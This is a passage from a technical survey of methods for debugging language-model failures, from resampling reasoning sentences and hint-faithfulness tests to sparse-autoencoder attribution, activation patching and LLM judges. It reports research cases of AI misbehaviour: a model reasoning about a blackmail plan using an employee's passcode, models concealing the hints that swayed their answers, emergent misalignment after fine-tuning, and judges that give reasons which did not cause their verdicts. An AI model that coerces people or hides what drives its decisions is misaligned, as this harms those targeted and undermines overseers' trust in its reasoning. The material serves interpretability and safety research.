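In one blackmail transcript, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode. The model went on discussing his keycard and passcode without addressing the doubt. In another, the model was considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode when resampling produced the sentence "However, that's speculative." The model then turned to a different plan, an email to the board.

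An edit can understate the effect of an idea if the model ignores a sentence that doesn't fit or soon returns to its earlier plan. If the refund agent ignores "But does the policy allow this?", that doesn't show that doubts about the policy never affect its decisions.

The resampled sentences may work better partly because they are more relevant, and not only because the model wrote them. In these examples, "However, that's speculative" is a specific objection to the plan just before it, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

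The advantage also varies with the task. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation may depend less on its context than a change of strategy does.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers have studied unstated causes most directly by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Many papers call the reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't.

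*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

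Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim about their own previous answer.

Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0. He counted a hint as effective if the answer changed to the suggested option. Some answers may have changed to that option by chance or because of the extra text. In those cases the hint played no part, so leaving it out of the reasoning would be correct, but the method would count the omission as unfaithful. A paraphrase control would therefore be useful.

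The choice of judge also affects the results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases from Young's data. A search for telltale words gives an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of three language models raises it to 82.6%. The rate is 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints from a professor, Young reports 97.3% with the word search and panel but 53.9% with Claude. A model can mention a professor's opinion without relying on it, so the two figures partly measure different things.

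### When an omitted hint still works through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful, because a chain of thought is a short account of a very large computation and may be accurate but incomplete. They drew 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For one small Gemma model given the professor hint, the estimate was close to 90% at *k* = 16. They take this as a sign that single responses often leave out something the model could have included.

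This doesn't help much with a single failed run. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a developer reading one response would usually find no mention. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference to the small models.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is more useful for debugging. They separate two ways a hint can change an answer. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when they add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when they leave the hint out but use the reasoning the model wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint and the reasoning written without it, 25% when only the hint is added, and 60% when only the reasoning is replaced.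 The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on some sets and smaller on others. The written reasoning was therefore at least partly a cause of the decision, not just an explanation added afterward.

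Their judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors affect which responses they counted as not mentioning the hint. When they repeated two of their other tests on responses that contained none of the hint's words, the conclusions stayed the same.

### Moving biased reasoning to a clean prompt

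Macar and colleagues used a similar exchange to see where in the reasoning the hint takes effect. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the response's first sentence to a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end.

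The share of continuations with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the researchers moved more sentences. The conference abstract of *Thought Branches* describes "smooth and cumulative influences rather than single-step pivots". A model that had not seen the hint generally continued the biased reasoning without immediately backtracking, so no single sentence contained an obvious flaw. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

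When a bias is spread over several sentences, a search for the divergence point or the decisive step will return one sentence, but that sentence may account for only a small part of the change. Suppose the old email makes the refund agent slightly more likely to notice the customer's loyalty, then slightly more likely to describe the policy as flexible, and then slightly less likely to check the delivery date. Correcting any one of these sentences would leave most of the bias in place, so the developer would do better to remove the email.

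However, some of the rise comes from how the responses were chosen. Every response ended with the hinted answer, so the final share had to be high. A response that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rise. The gradual shape of the curve is more informative than the rise itself, but a control would help show how much of that shape comes from the hint.

intentionallydense's *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an undated blog post, provides a related control. It reports a repeat of the experiment in which two smaller models continued the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning. With the complete hinted reasoning, the share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a small DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in a small Qwen model. Correct reasoning, written without a hint, moved the same two models towards the right answer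 by similar amounts, 57 and 48 percentage points. These models seem to follow most reasoning that they are given, whether or not a hint shaped it.

The Qwen model resisted some of the transplanted reasoning, whether biased or correct, mainly when it already favoured a different answer. According to the post, 47 entries in the original data contained only 38 different questions. The 40 problems may therefore represent fewer than 40 independent questions.

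### Small effects of a name

The job-applicant experiment shows another kind of hidden influence. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B résumés for an IT job, changing only the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Models almost never mention race or gender as a reason for such decisions. For each of eight résumés, the researchers grouped similar sentences the model wrote and measured how much the chance of an interview changed after a sentence from each group.

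Most effects were small. On one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points, and on another, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to favour an interview, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. This estimate doesn't come from resampling, so it is weaker evidence that the sentences caused the difference.

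A developer who compares one response for each name might find only ordinary remarks about experience and seniority. The bias is in how often the model makes each remark, so the developer needs many responses to see it.

### Thresholds, judges and cost

All the resampling results depend on a rule for when two sentences mean the same thing. Both teams convert sentences into lists of numbers and treat two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the data. The median is a convenient cut-off with no special connection to meaning. "She has 30 days to return them" and "She has 14 days to return them" share almost all their words, so the software may count them as the same and discard the replacement that matters most. In the refund case, the developer can avoid this by grouping the replacements according to the deadline they give.

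Macar and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to label both the sentences and the outcomes. A systematic labeling mistake could explain why self-preservation scored lowest. Random mistakes in the sentence labels don't easily explain it, because they would make the categories look more alike.

The evidence comes from few models. The main results in *Thought Anchors* concern one model and ten problems, and the blackmail results concern four models in one scenario. Macar and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

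Bogdan and colleagues also try to trace influence without resampling, by blocking the model from using one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens change. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares the resulting scores with the logical links between steps in a set of mathematical solutions. The scores predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest steps. This criticism doesn't apply to the resampling test, and a logical link in the text need not match a causal link in the model.

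*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling because it takes a lot of computation and measures effects less locally, since everything after the resampled sentence can change. It instead removes or hides earlier parts of the reasoning and measures the effect on a later sentence the model originally wrote. This helps to trace how the parts of one response depend on each other, but a developer who wants to know whether the customer gets a refund needs the less local effect, which includes changes to the later text.

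In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) also keep the response fixed, but change the prompt. They compare the probabilities for each next token with and without a suggestion, which avoids differences due to sampling. They train a small add-on to the model to reproduce the effect of the changed prompt, and use it to find the places that matter. They tried this on two small models whose reasoning didn't acknowledge the suggestion.

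The average solution in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences, so testing each sentence with 100 continuations takes about 14,400 runs. A developer who suspects one sentence can begin with 200 runs, 100 that keep the sentence and 100 that replace it, and add more if too few of the replacements differ in meaning.

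## Comparing a model's internal activity on paired responses

A general tendency to please customers could lead the refund agent to break the policy without appearing in its written reasoning. Developers with access to the model's internals can look for such a tendency in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. They compare these numbers between a failing case and a reference, then change the ones that differ and see whether the failure goes away.

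### Activations and features

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents each idea with many numbers that it also uses for other ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry is called a feature and corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations. The autoencoder that OpenAI trained for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, but only 64 are active on any one token.

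Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly, so the names are interpretations and may be wrong. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders also do worse than simple baselines on a test called AxBench.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can have unexpected effects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model first suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer is one that shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

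In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, then tested each of the top 1,000 by steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token to amplify the feature, or subtracting it to suppress the feature.

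The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

This feature ranked tenth by increase in activity. The other nine of the ten strongest features for steering ranked between 31st and 573rd, so the nine features whose activity rose most were not among the ten strongest. Fine-tuning can change a model's tone or confidence along with its intentions, and a feature may become more active as a result of the new behaviour without causing it. The largest difference in activity, like the most obvious difference between two texts, therefore does not prove what caused the behaviour.

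The toxic persona feature also doesn't account for everything the fine-tuned models did. The models trained on bad advice had overall misalignment scores of 56 to 71%, close to the steered model's 57%. But on a test of factual accuracy they gave wrong answers 61 to 92% of the time, while the steered model, like the original, gave none. Wang and colleagues found no single feature that reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

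Higher activity also doesn't always lead to the behaviour. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. This may make the feature useful as an early warning, but a developer who finds it active in one failed run can't conclude that it caused the failure.

### Attribution on two completions of one prompt

Comparing two models requires a closely related model that behaves well, which a developer may not have. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) describes a method that uses a single model. The researchers take pairs of completions that the model wrote for the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and look for features that made the bad completion more likely relative to the acceptable one.

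The direct way to test a feature is to set its activity in the prompt to an average value and recompute the probability of the completion. Testing two million features this way would take two million runs. The method instead estimates each effect from the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each activation would change that probability. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation.

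For one token of the prompt, the attribution of a feature is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here *a* is the list of activations at that token, *ā* is their average over a large set of prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction, so (*a* − *ā*) · *d* is the feature's excess over its average. *g* is the gradient of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the completion's probability, so *g* · *d* is the slope of the loss along the feature. This slope is negative if the feature makes the completion more likely, and the minus sign turns it into a positive attribution.

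The researchers calculate δ for both completions and subtract:

Δ = δ(bad) − δ(acceptable)

The method averages the result over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. The model processes the prompt before it generates a completion, so the prompt's activations are identical for both completions. Only the gradients differ, and a feature that helps both completions equally cancels out.

The following invented example applies this to the shoe shop. The bad completion promises 30 days and the acceptable one promises 14. The numbers below are for one token in the old email.

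| Feature | Excess over average | Slope for "30 days" | Slope for "14 days" | δ for "30 days" | δ for "14 days" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise by staff | 4 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Footwear | 6 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The footwear feature is the most active and has the highest attribution for the bad completion, but it supports the correct answer just as much. The flattery feature has the steepest slopes, so amplifying it would strongly favour "30 days", but its activity is no higher than average here, so none of the failure is attributed to it. For the staff-promise feature, a Δ of 2.0 means that lowering the feature's activity to its average would divide the ratio of the bad completion's probability to the acceptable one's by about *e*², or 7.4, if the estimate is accurate.

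### The two OpenAI studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after it was fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions. They used 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

In each study, the researchers compared the 100 features with the largest attribution difference with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Because steering is a separate test from attribution, this is good evidence that attribution identifies better candidate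 causes than activity differences do.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It was most active on heated political argument, and the words most closely aligned with its direction included "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers called it "provocative". Amplifying it also had the strongest effect, a "53% increase in misalignment" in the first study and a 40% increase in undesirable validation in the second.

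Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't state whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. If a model validates users inappropriately in 10% of its answers, an increase of 40 points raises the rate to 50%, but a relative increase of 40% raises it only to 14%. The 53% must be in points, because they measured it on a model that showed no misaligned behaviour before steering, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. About half of that model's answers were therefore misaligned after steering. The 40% is probably in points too, since Wang and colleagues reported absolute changes in the earlier study.

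### From amplifying a feature to explaining a failure

Amplifying the provocative feature shows that it can produce the behaviour, but something else may have produced it in the original completions. Similarly, a developer could make the refund agent promise 30 days by ordering it to in the prompt, but this wouldn't show that such an order caused the earlier failure. The steered completions may also be a different kind of failure. GPT-5 described text written under the provocative feature as aggressive and incendiary, "often using violent or extreme rhetoric", which doesn't sound much like a model too quick to agree with its user.

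Suppressing a feature in the model that fails is a better test of whether the failure depended on that feature. Many of the features chosen by attribution reduced the bad behaviour when suppressed. But steering subtracts the same amount at every token and can push a feature far below its usual level, which may disrupt other things. OpenAI notes that steered responses are sometimes incoherent and that the method can feel like a "blunt instrument". A developer can test this dependence more directly by setting the feature to its average on the failing prompts only, resampling the responses and comparing the failure rates.

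Both completions came from the same prompt, so random sampling determined which one went wrong, and attribution can only show what made the bad one likely enough to appear. The attribution also covers only the prompt, so it would miss a feature that becomes active after the reply begins, such as one triggered by a cheerful opening.

The choice of pairs also limits the result. The researchers used prompts that sometimes led to one kind of completion and sometimes to the other. If the model fails on a prompt every time, there is no pair to compare, and those failures may have another cause. In each study, the researchers also examined only one middle layer of one model.

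### When the gradient gives a poor estimate

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but lowering a feature to its average may be a large change. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their estimate is decent only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study this error for a closely related method. They add a second term that accounts for how the slope itself changes. If *s* is the size of the change, *m* the slope and *h* the rate at which the slope changes, the corrected estimate is

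m·s + ½·h·s²

In the shoe shop example, lowering the staff promise feature to its average changes it by −4. The slope of the log ratio between the two completions is 0.5, so the earlier estimate of the effect was 0.5 × (−4) = −2.0. If *h* is 0.1, the second term is ½ × 0.1 × 16 = 0.8, and the corrected effect is −2.0 + 0.8 = −1.2. Removing the feature's excess would then make the ratio 3.3 times smaller, compared with 7.4 times in the first estimate.

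Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first as a reliability score, here 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. A score near 1 means that the effect could be close to zero or have the opposite sign. A developer can't judge the estimate's reliability from the component alone, because most of the error comes from how later layers respond. The component's own curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network. They suggest screening all components with the low-compute estimate and correcting only those with high scores. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

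### Copying internal states between two runs

Activation patching measures the effect directly. It uses two runs, a clean one in which the model behaves as wanted and a corrupted one in which something in the prompt has changed:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations at one place with those saved from the clean run.
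4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean one.

Suppose the corrupted prompt contains the email promising 30 days and the clean prompt contains the same email with "14" in place of "30". The model gives "30" a probability of 0.55 in the corrupted run and 0.05 in the clean one. After the developer copies the clean activations for the email's number at layer 12, the probability in the corrupted run falls to 0.15. The patch has removed

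(0.55 − 0.15) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 80%

of the difference, so much of the email's influence passes through that place.

A different clean prompt might lead the developer to a different place in the model. If the clean prompt contained an email about boot sizes, the important activations might be those that register any promise by staff. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) observes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The result also depends on how the developer measures the output and how many activations they copy at once. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the advice to treat a patching result as evidence of a contribution under one setup, not as a full account of how the model works.

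*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies patching to failures in which a model uses a word it has been told to avoid. The researchers ran 250 prompts with and without the instruction and copied activations between the two runs one layer at a time. As a simple check, they confirmed that a run with no patch gave exactly the original probability. Developers can test replay software in a similar way, by restoring an agent's run without changing it.

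A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the patched location is irrelevant. The model may carry the same information elsewhere, as when the email and the help page both gave 30 days. Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. The reverse patch, which copies the corrupted activations into the clean run, shows whether they are enough to cause the failure there, even if the model has a backup.

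### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers have corrected facts in a model by editing it where patching located the information. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the subject's name. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise reduced this to 0.001. Restoring the clean activations at different layers then showed which layers the information about Seattle passed through. An editing method called ROME changed the model's weights, its learned numbers, at a layer chosen from such results.

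In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit for a particular fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects.

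One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with other editing methods and measures of success. Across all versions of the task, it explained at most 3.2 percentage points of variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model carries at another. They conclude that finding where the information is, which is the aim of causal tracing, is a different problem from finding where an edit will change the output. Likewise, adding a final line to the shop's prompt saying that refunds end after 14 days might correct the reply wherever the "30" came from.

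In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. Earlier work had made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The same change worked much worse on random heads, which suggested that the 16 were special. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the original 16, and both sets did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these were just as effective alone. A successful edit to a head is therefore very weak evidence that truthfulness is located there.

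Later studies show that locating a fact can still be useful. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that causal tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as the best position for an edit, both in ordinary models and in ones that fill in masked words. The best layers to edit overlapped with those found by tracing but didn't exactly match them, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing them. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), several editing methods removed old facts about athletes, but editing components chosen by hand did the least damage to the model's other abilities.

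OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* provides another example of a repair that doesn't identify the cause. It examines the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring the feature with the largest drop brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. But suppressing many of the features that worked best for repair did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI calls them protective features. Their loss may still have contributed to the failure in combination with other changes, which suppressing one feature at a time wouldn't reveal.

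### Patches that work by another route

A patch can also produce the expected answer in a way the model never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched activations often fall outside the range that occurs naturally. This may be harmless, but it may also trigger computations in later layers that ordinary prompts don't. Off-policy text poses a similar problem, since it also makes the model continue from a state it would not have reached.

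Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters so that they could study the problem with known answers. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. One task was to change the pronoun that follows a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

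Interventions found by an automatic search were especially misleading. The search looks for a direction in the activations that changes the answer when swapped between two runs, whether or not the change works through the model's usual pathway. On the pronoun task, when the search ran on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes worked mainly through those planted pathways. Two common measures of how far the patched activations were from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading successes on this task.

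Liu and Chen's own test repeats the patch while keeping each unit in the later layers within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the patch's effect disappears, that effect probably depended on unnatural activity. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed single units out of their range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

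In three of the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search on a grammar task, but the researchers had deliberately prevented that search from using the genuine signal. The low rates suggest that this problem is rare in ordinary patching, but they don't rule out misleading patches in which each unit stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural.

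## From a few pairs to a general explanation

Editing the prompt or experimenting on the model's internals explains a failure only in the cases the developer tests. To anticipate other failures, the shoe shop needs a general explanation, such as "the assistant gives more weight to employees' emails than to the policy", but a single pair usually fits several such explanations.

### Three explanations of one repair

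Suppose the assistant wrongly promises 30 days in 20 of 100 runs with the old email and almost never without it. The email is long and, although old, is dated later than the policy. Three people on the team each have an explanation:

- **Number:** the assistant repeats any refund period that a member of staff has given.
- **Date:** the assistant follows whichever document has the latest date.
- **Length:** the email makes the prompt so long that the assistant overlooks the policy and falls back on the 30 days common in retail.

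All three predict that deleting the email will help. The table shows what each predicts for four further edits.

| Edit | Number | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the email's "30" to "45" | Wrong replies say 45 days | Wrong replies say 45 days | Wrong replies still say 30 days |
| Replace the email with an equally long one about boot sizes | Failures stop | Failures stop | Failures continue |
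| Keep only the email's date and its promise | Failures continue | Failures continue | Failures stop |
| Date the email before the policy | Failures continue | Failures stop | Failures continue |

The first three edits distinguish the length explanation from the other two, but only changing the date distinguishes the number explanation from the date explanation. A developer who believes the number explanation could run the first three edits, see every prediction come true, and still be wrong. If changing the date cuts the failures from 20 to 10, the number and the date may both matter.

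It is often easy to think of explanations for a failure. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models, including a model answering an English prompt in Russian. An earlier study had used a tool that reads activations to find a cause for each behaviour. Given only the descriptions, the Claude models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour.

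### Sorting many pairs with LLM Comparator

A developer with hundreds of pairs can look for patterns that one pair would not reveal. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool of the same name, designed for people who compare a new model with an existing one. A third model, the judge, reads both responses to each prompt, rates them from 1.5 (the first is much better) to −1.5 (the second is much better), and gives a short reason. People often repeat the rating several times and average the scores. According to Google's *LLM Comparator* page, the tool can also compare two prompts for one model, so the shop could compare its prompt with and without old correspondence.

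The tool then summarises the results in three ways. It shows how often each side wins in each slice of the data, such as coding or email writing. It groups the judge's reasons under headings such as "is more concise" and counts how often the reasons under each heading favour each side. It also finds phrases that one side uses more often, and lets users count features they define, such as word count or the presence of bullet points.

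Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use their comparison tool. One employee sorted the pairs by score and read those where the new model did worst. On one coding prompt, the new model had given only code, while the older model had added an explanation. The employee found several similar cases among the coding prompts and saw that the older model was favoured much more often under the heading "Provide clear explanations". This led the employee to suspect a specific change the team had made to the new model.

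The summary helped this person go from one odd response to a pattern across many prompts, but it couldn't show that the suspected change caused the pattern.

### Judges that react to the order of the answers

The scores and the reasons come from the judge, and a judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open models judge 534 pairs in both orders. The swap changed 31 to 50% of the verdicts. On those pairs, the judges' original verdicts were right 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of the 100 verdicts they checked for each judge, so averaging repeated ratings would not have revealed the problem.

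Larger models also have this weakness. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 11 judges on pairs of research ideas. Ten gave consistent verdicts in both orders for 70.6 to 92.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 45.0%. In *mimeo* (2026), the figure ranged from 54 to 88% for Claude Opus 5 and from 54 to 79% for GPT-5.6 Terra Pro, depending on the experiment and the question. The judges could also declare a tie, so the level expected from chance is not 50%.

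Suppose two versions of the refund assistant are equally good. On 30% of the pairs the judge picks whichever reply comes first, and on the rest it favours each version equally often. If the new version always comes first, it wins 30% + 35% = 65% of the comparisons, and the developer would probably conclude that it's better.

The order of the two replies matters less when one is clearly better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a stronger model with a weaker one, and the same model won overall in all 10 reruns, whichever position it had. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that order effects occur mostly in close pairs. Close pairs are common in debugging, because a small edit to a prompt often leaves the two replies nearly the same. A slice may stand out in the summary only because its paired replies are unusually similar, so the judge's preference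 for one position decides more of the comparisons.

A simple precaution is to judge every pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does. In the refund example, each version would then win 35% of the comparisons and the other 30% would be ties.

### Plausible reasons that nobody has tested

A judge's stated reason may also have nothing to do with its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) falsely labelled one response in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first response 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but none of its written reasons mentioned the dates. Some judges mentioned the dates more often on factual questions. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of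 its reasons on those questions, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. These judges are older, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call this rationalization bias, where a judge regularly gives persuasive reasons that cite features that didn't cause its verdict. They also test for it by changing the labels and leaving the texts alone. In their remedy, the judge must write notes on each response, with quotations, before it chooses, and may not change them afterwards. They report that this made judges much less sensitive to labels.

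If 200 of the judge's reasons fall under "is more concise", the developer knows only that the judge wrote something like this 200 times. A word count can show whether the replies are shorter. The grouping may also contain mistakes, since it relies on a language model, as Kahng and colleagues acknowledge. And even an accurate reason explains only why the judge preferred a reply, not why the assistant wrote it.

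Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a model's chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was as famous as before. A developer could test the position explanation further by putting an obscure show first.

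### Comparing probabilities with BehaviorBox

Researchers can also compare two models without a judge's verdicts. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives both models the same existing text, about 80 million words in the main experiments, and records the probability each model assigns to every word. It combines these probabilities with a numerical description of the word's context. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of words that have similar contexts and similar differences between the two models' probabilities.

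The software keeps a group if the median gap in probability is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads examples from each group and names it, and the researchers correct or discard names that don't fit.

The method can find differences that don't show up in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text worse overall than the original model, but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that BehaviorBox found, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

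Predicting a word in someone else's text is different from generating it, so Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether the groups could be used to predict differences in the models' own writing. They chose eight words or symbols from the groups and predicted which of two 13-billion-parameter models would use each one more often. In 500 new texts from each model, six predictions held at the usual significance level. Only three, for tabs, "https" and commas, would pass a strict correction for the number of tests.

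The researchers describe BehaviorBox as a tool for generating hypotheses, which a developer still has to test. The models they compared are old, so the groups BehaviorBox found are of little use for current systems.

### Reading only the striking examples

People can't read thousands of pairs, and the pairs they choose may give the wrong impression. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its assistant on 1,000 questions. The new version's reply is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, and the judge tends to prefer longer replies. If the developer sorts the pairs by score and reads the 20 in which the new version did best, its reply will be longer in nearly all of them. The developer may then think the new version is wordier, although the two versions' replies are the same length on average.

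Reading 20 random pairs would correct this impression. The developer can also form an explanation from half of the questions and test it on the other half. Another employee in the study of LLM Comparator hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, which at least shows whether a person and the judge agree.

Published examples need the same care. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Karvonen and colleagues show four explained behaviours and say they picked them by hand. They also link to 20 randomly chosen investigations, so readers can see what a typical one looks like.

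### CHIVE and the misleading parameter names

The investigations come from a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic published in August 2026. It looks for unexpected behaviour and tests explanations of it in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of a large set of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
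2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. An investigator, usually the same Claude model, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model under study answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response.
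4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

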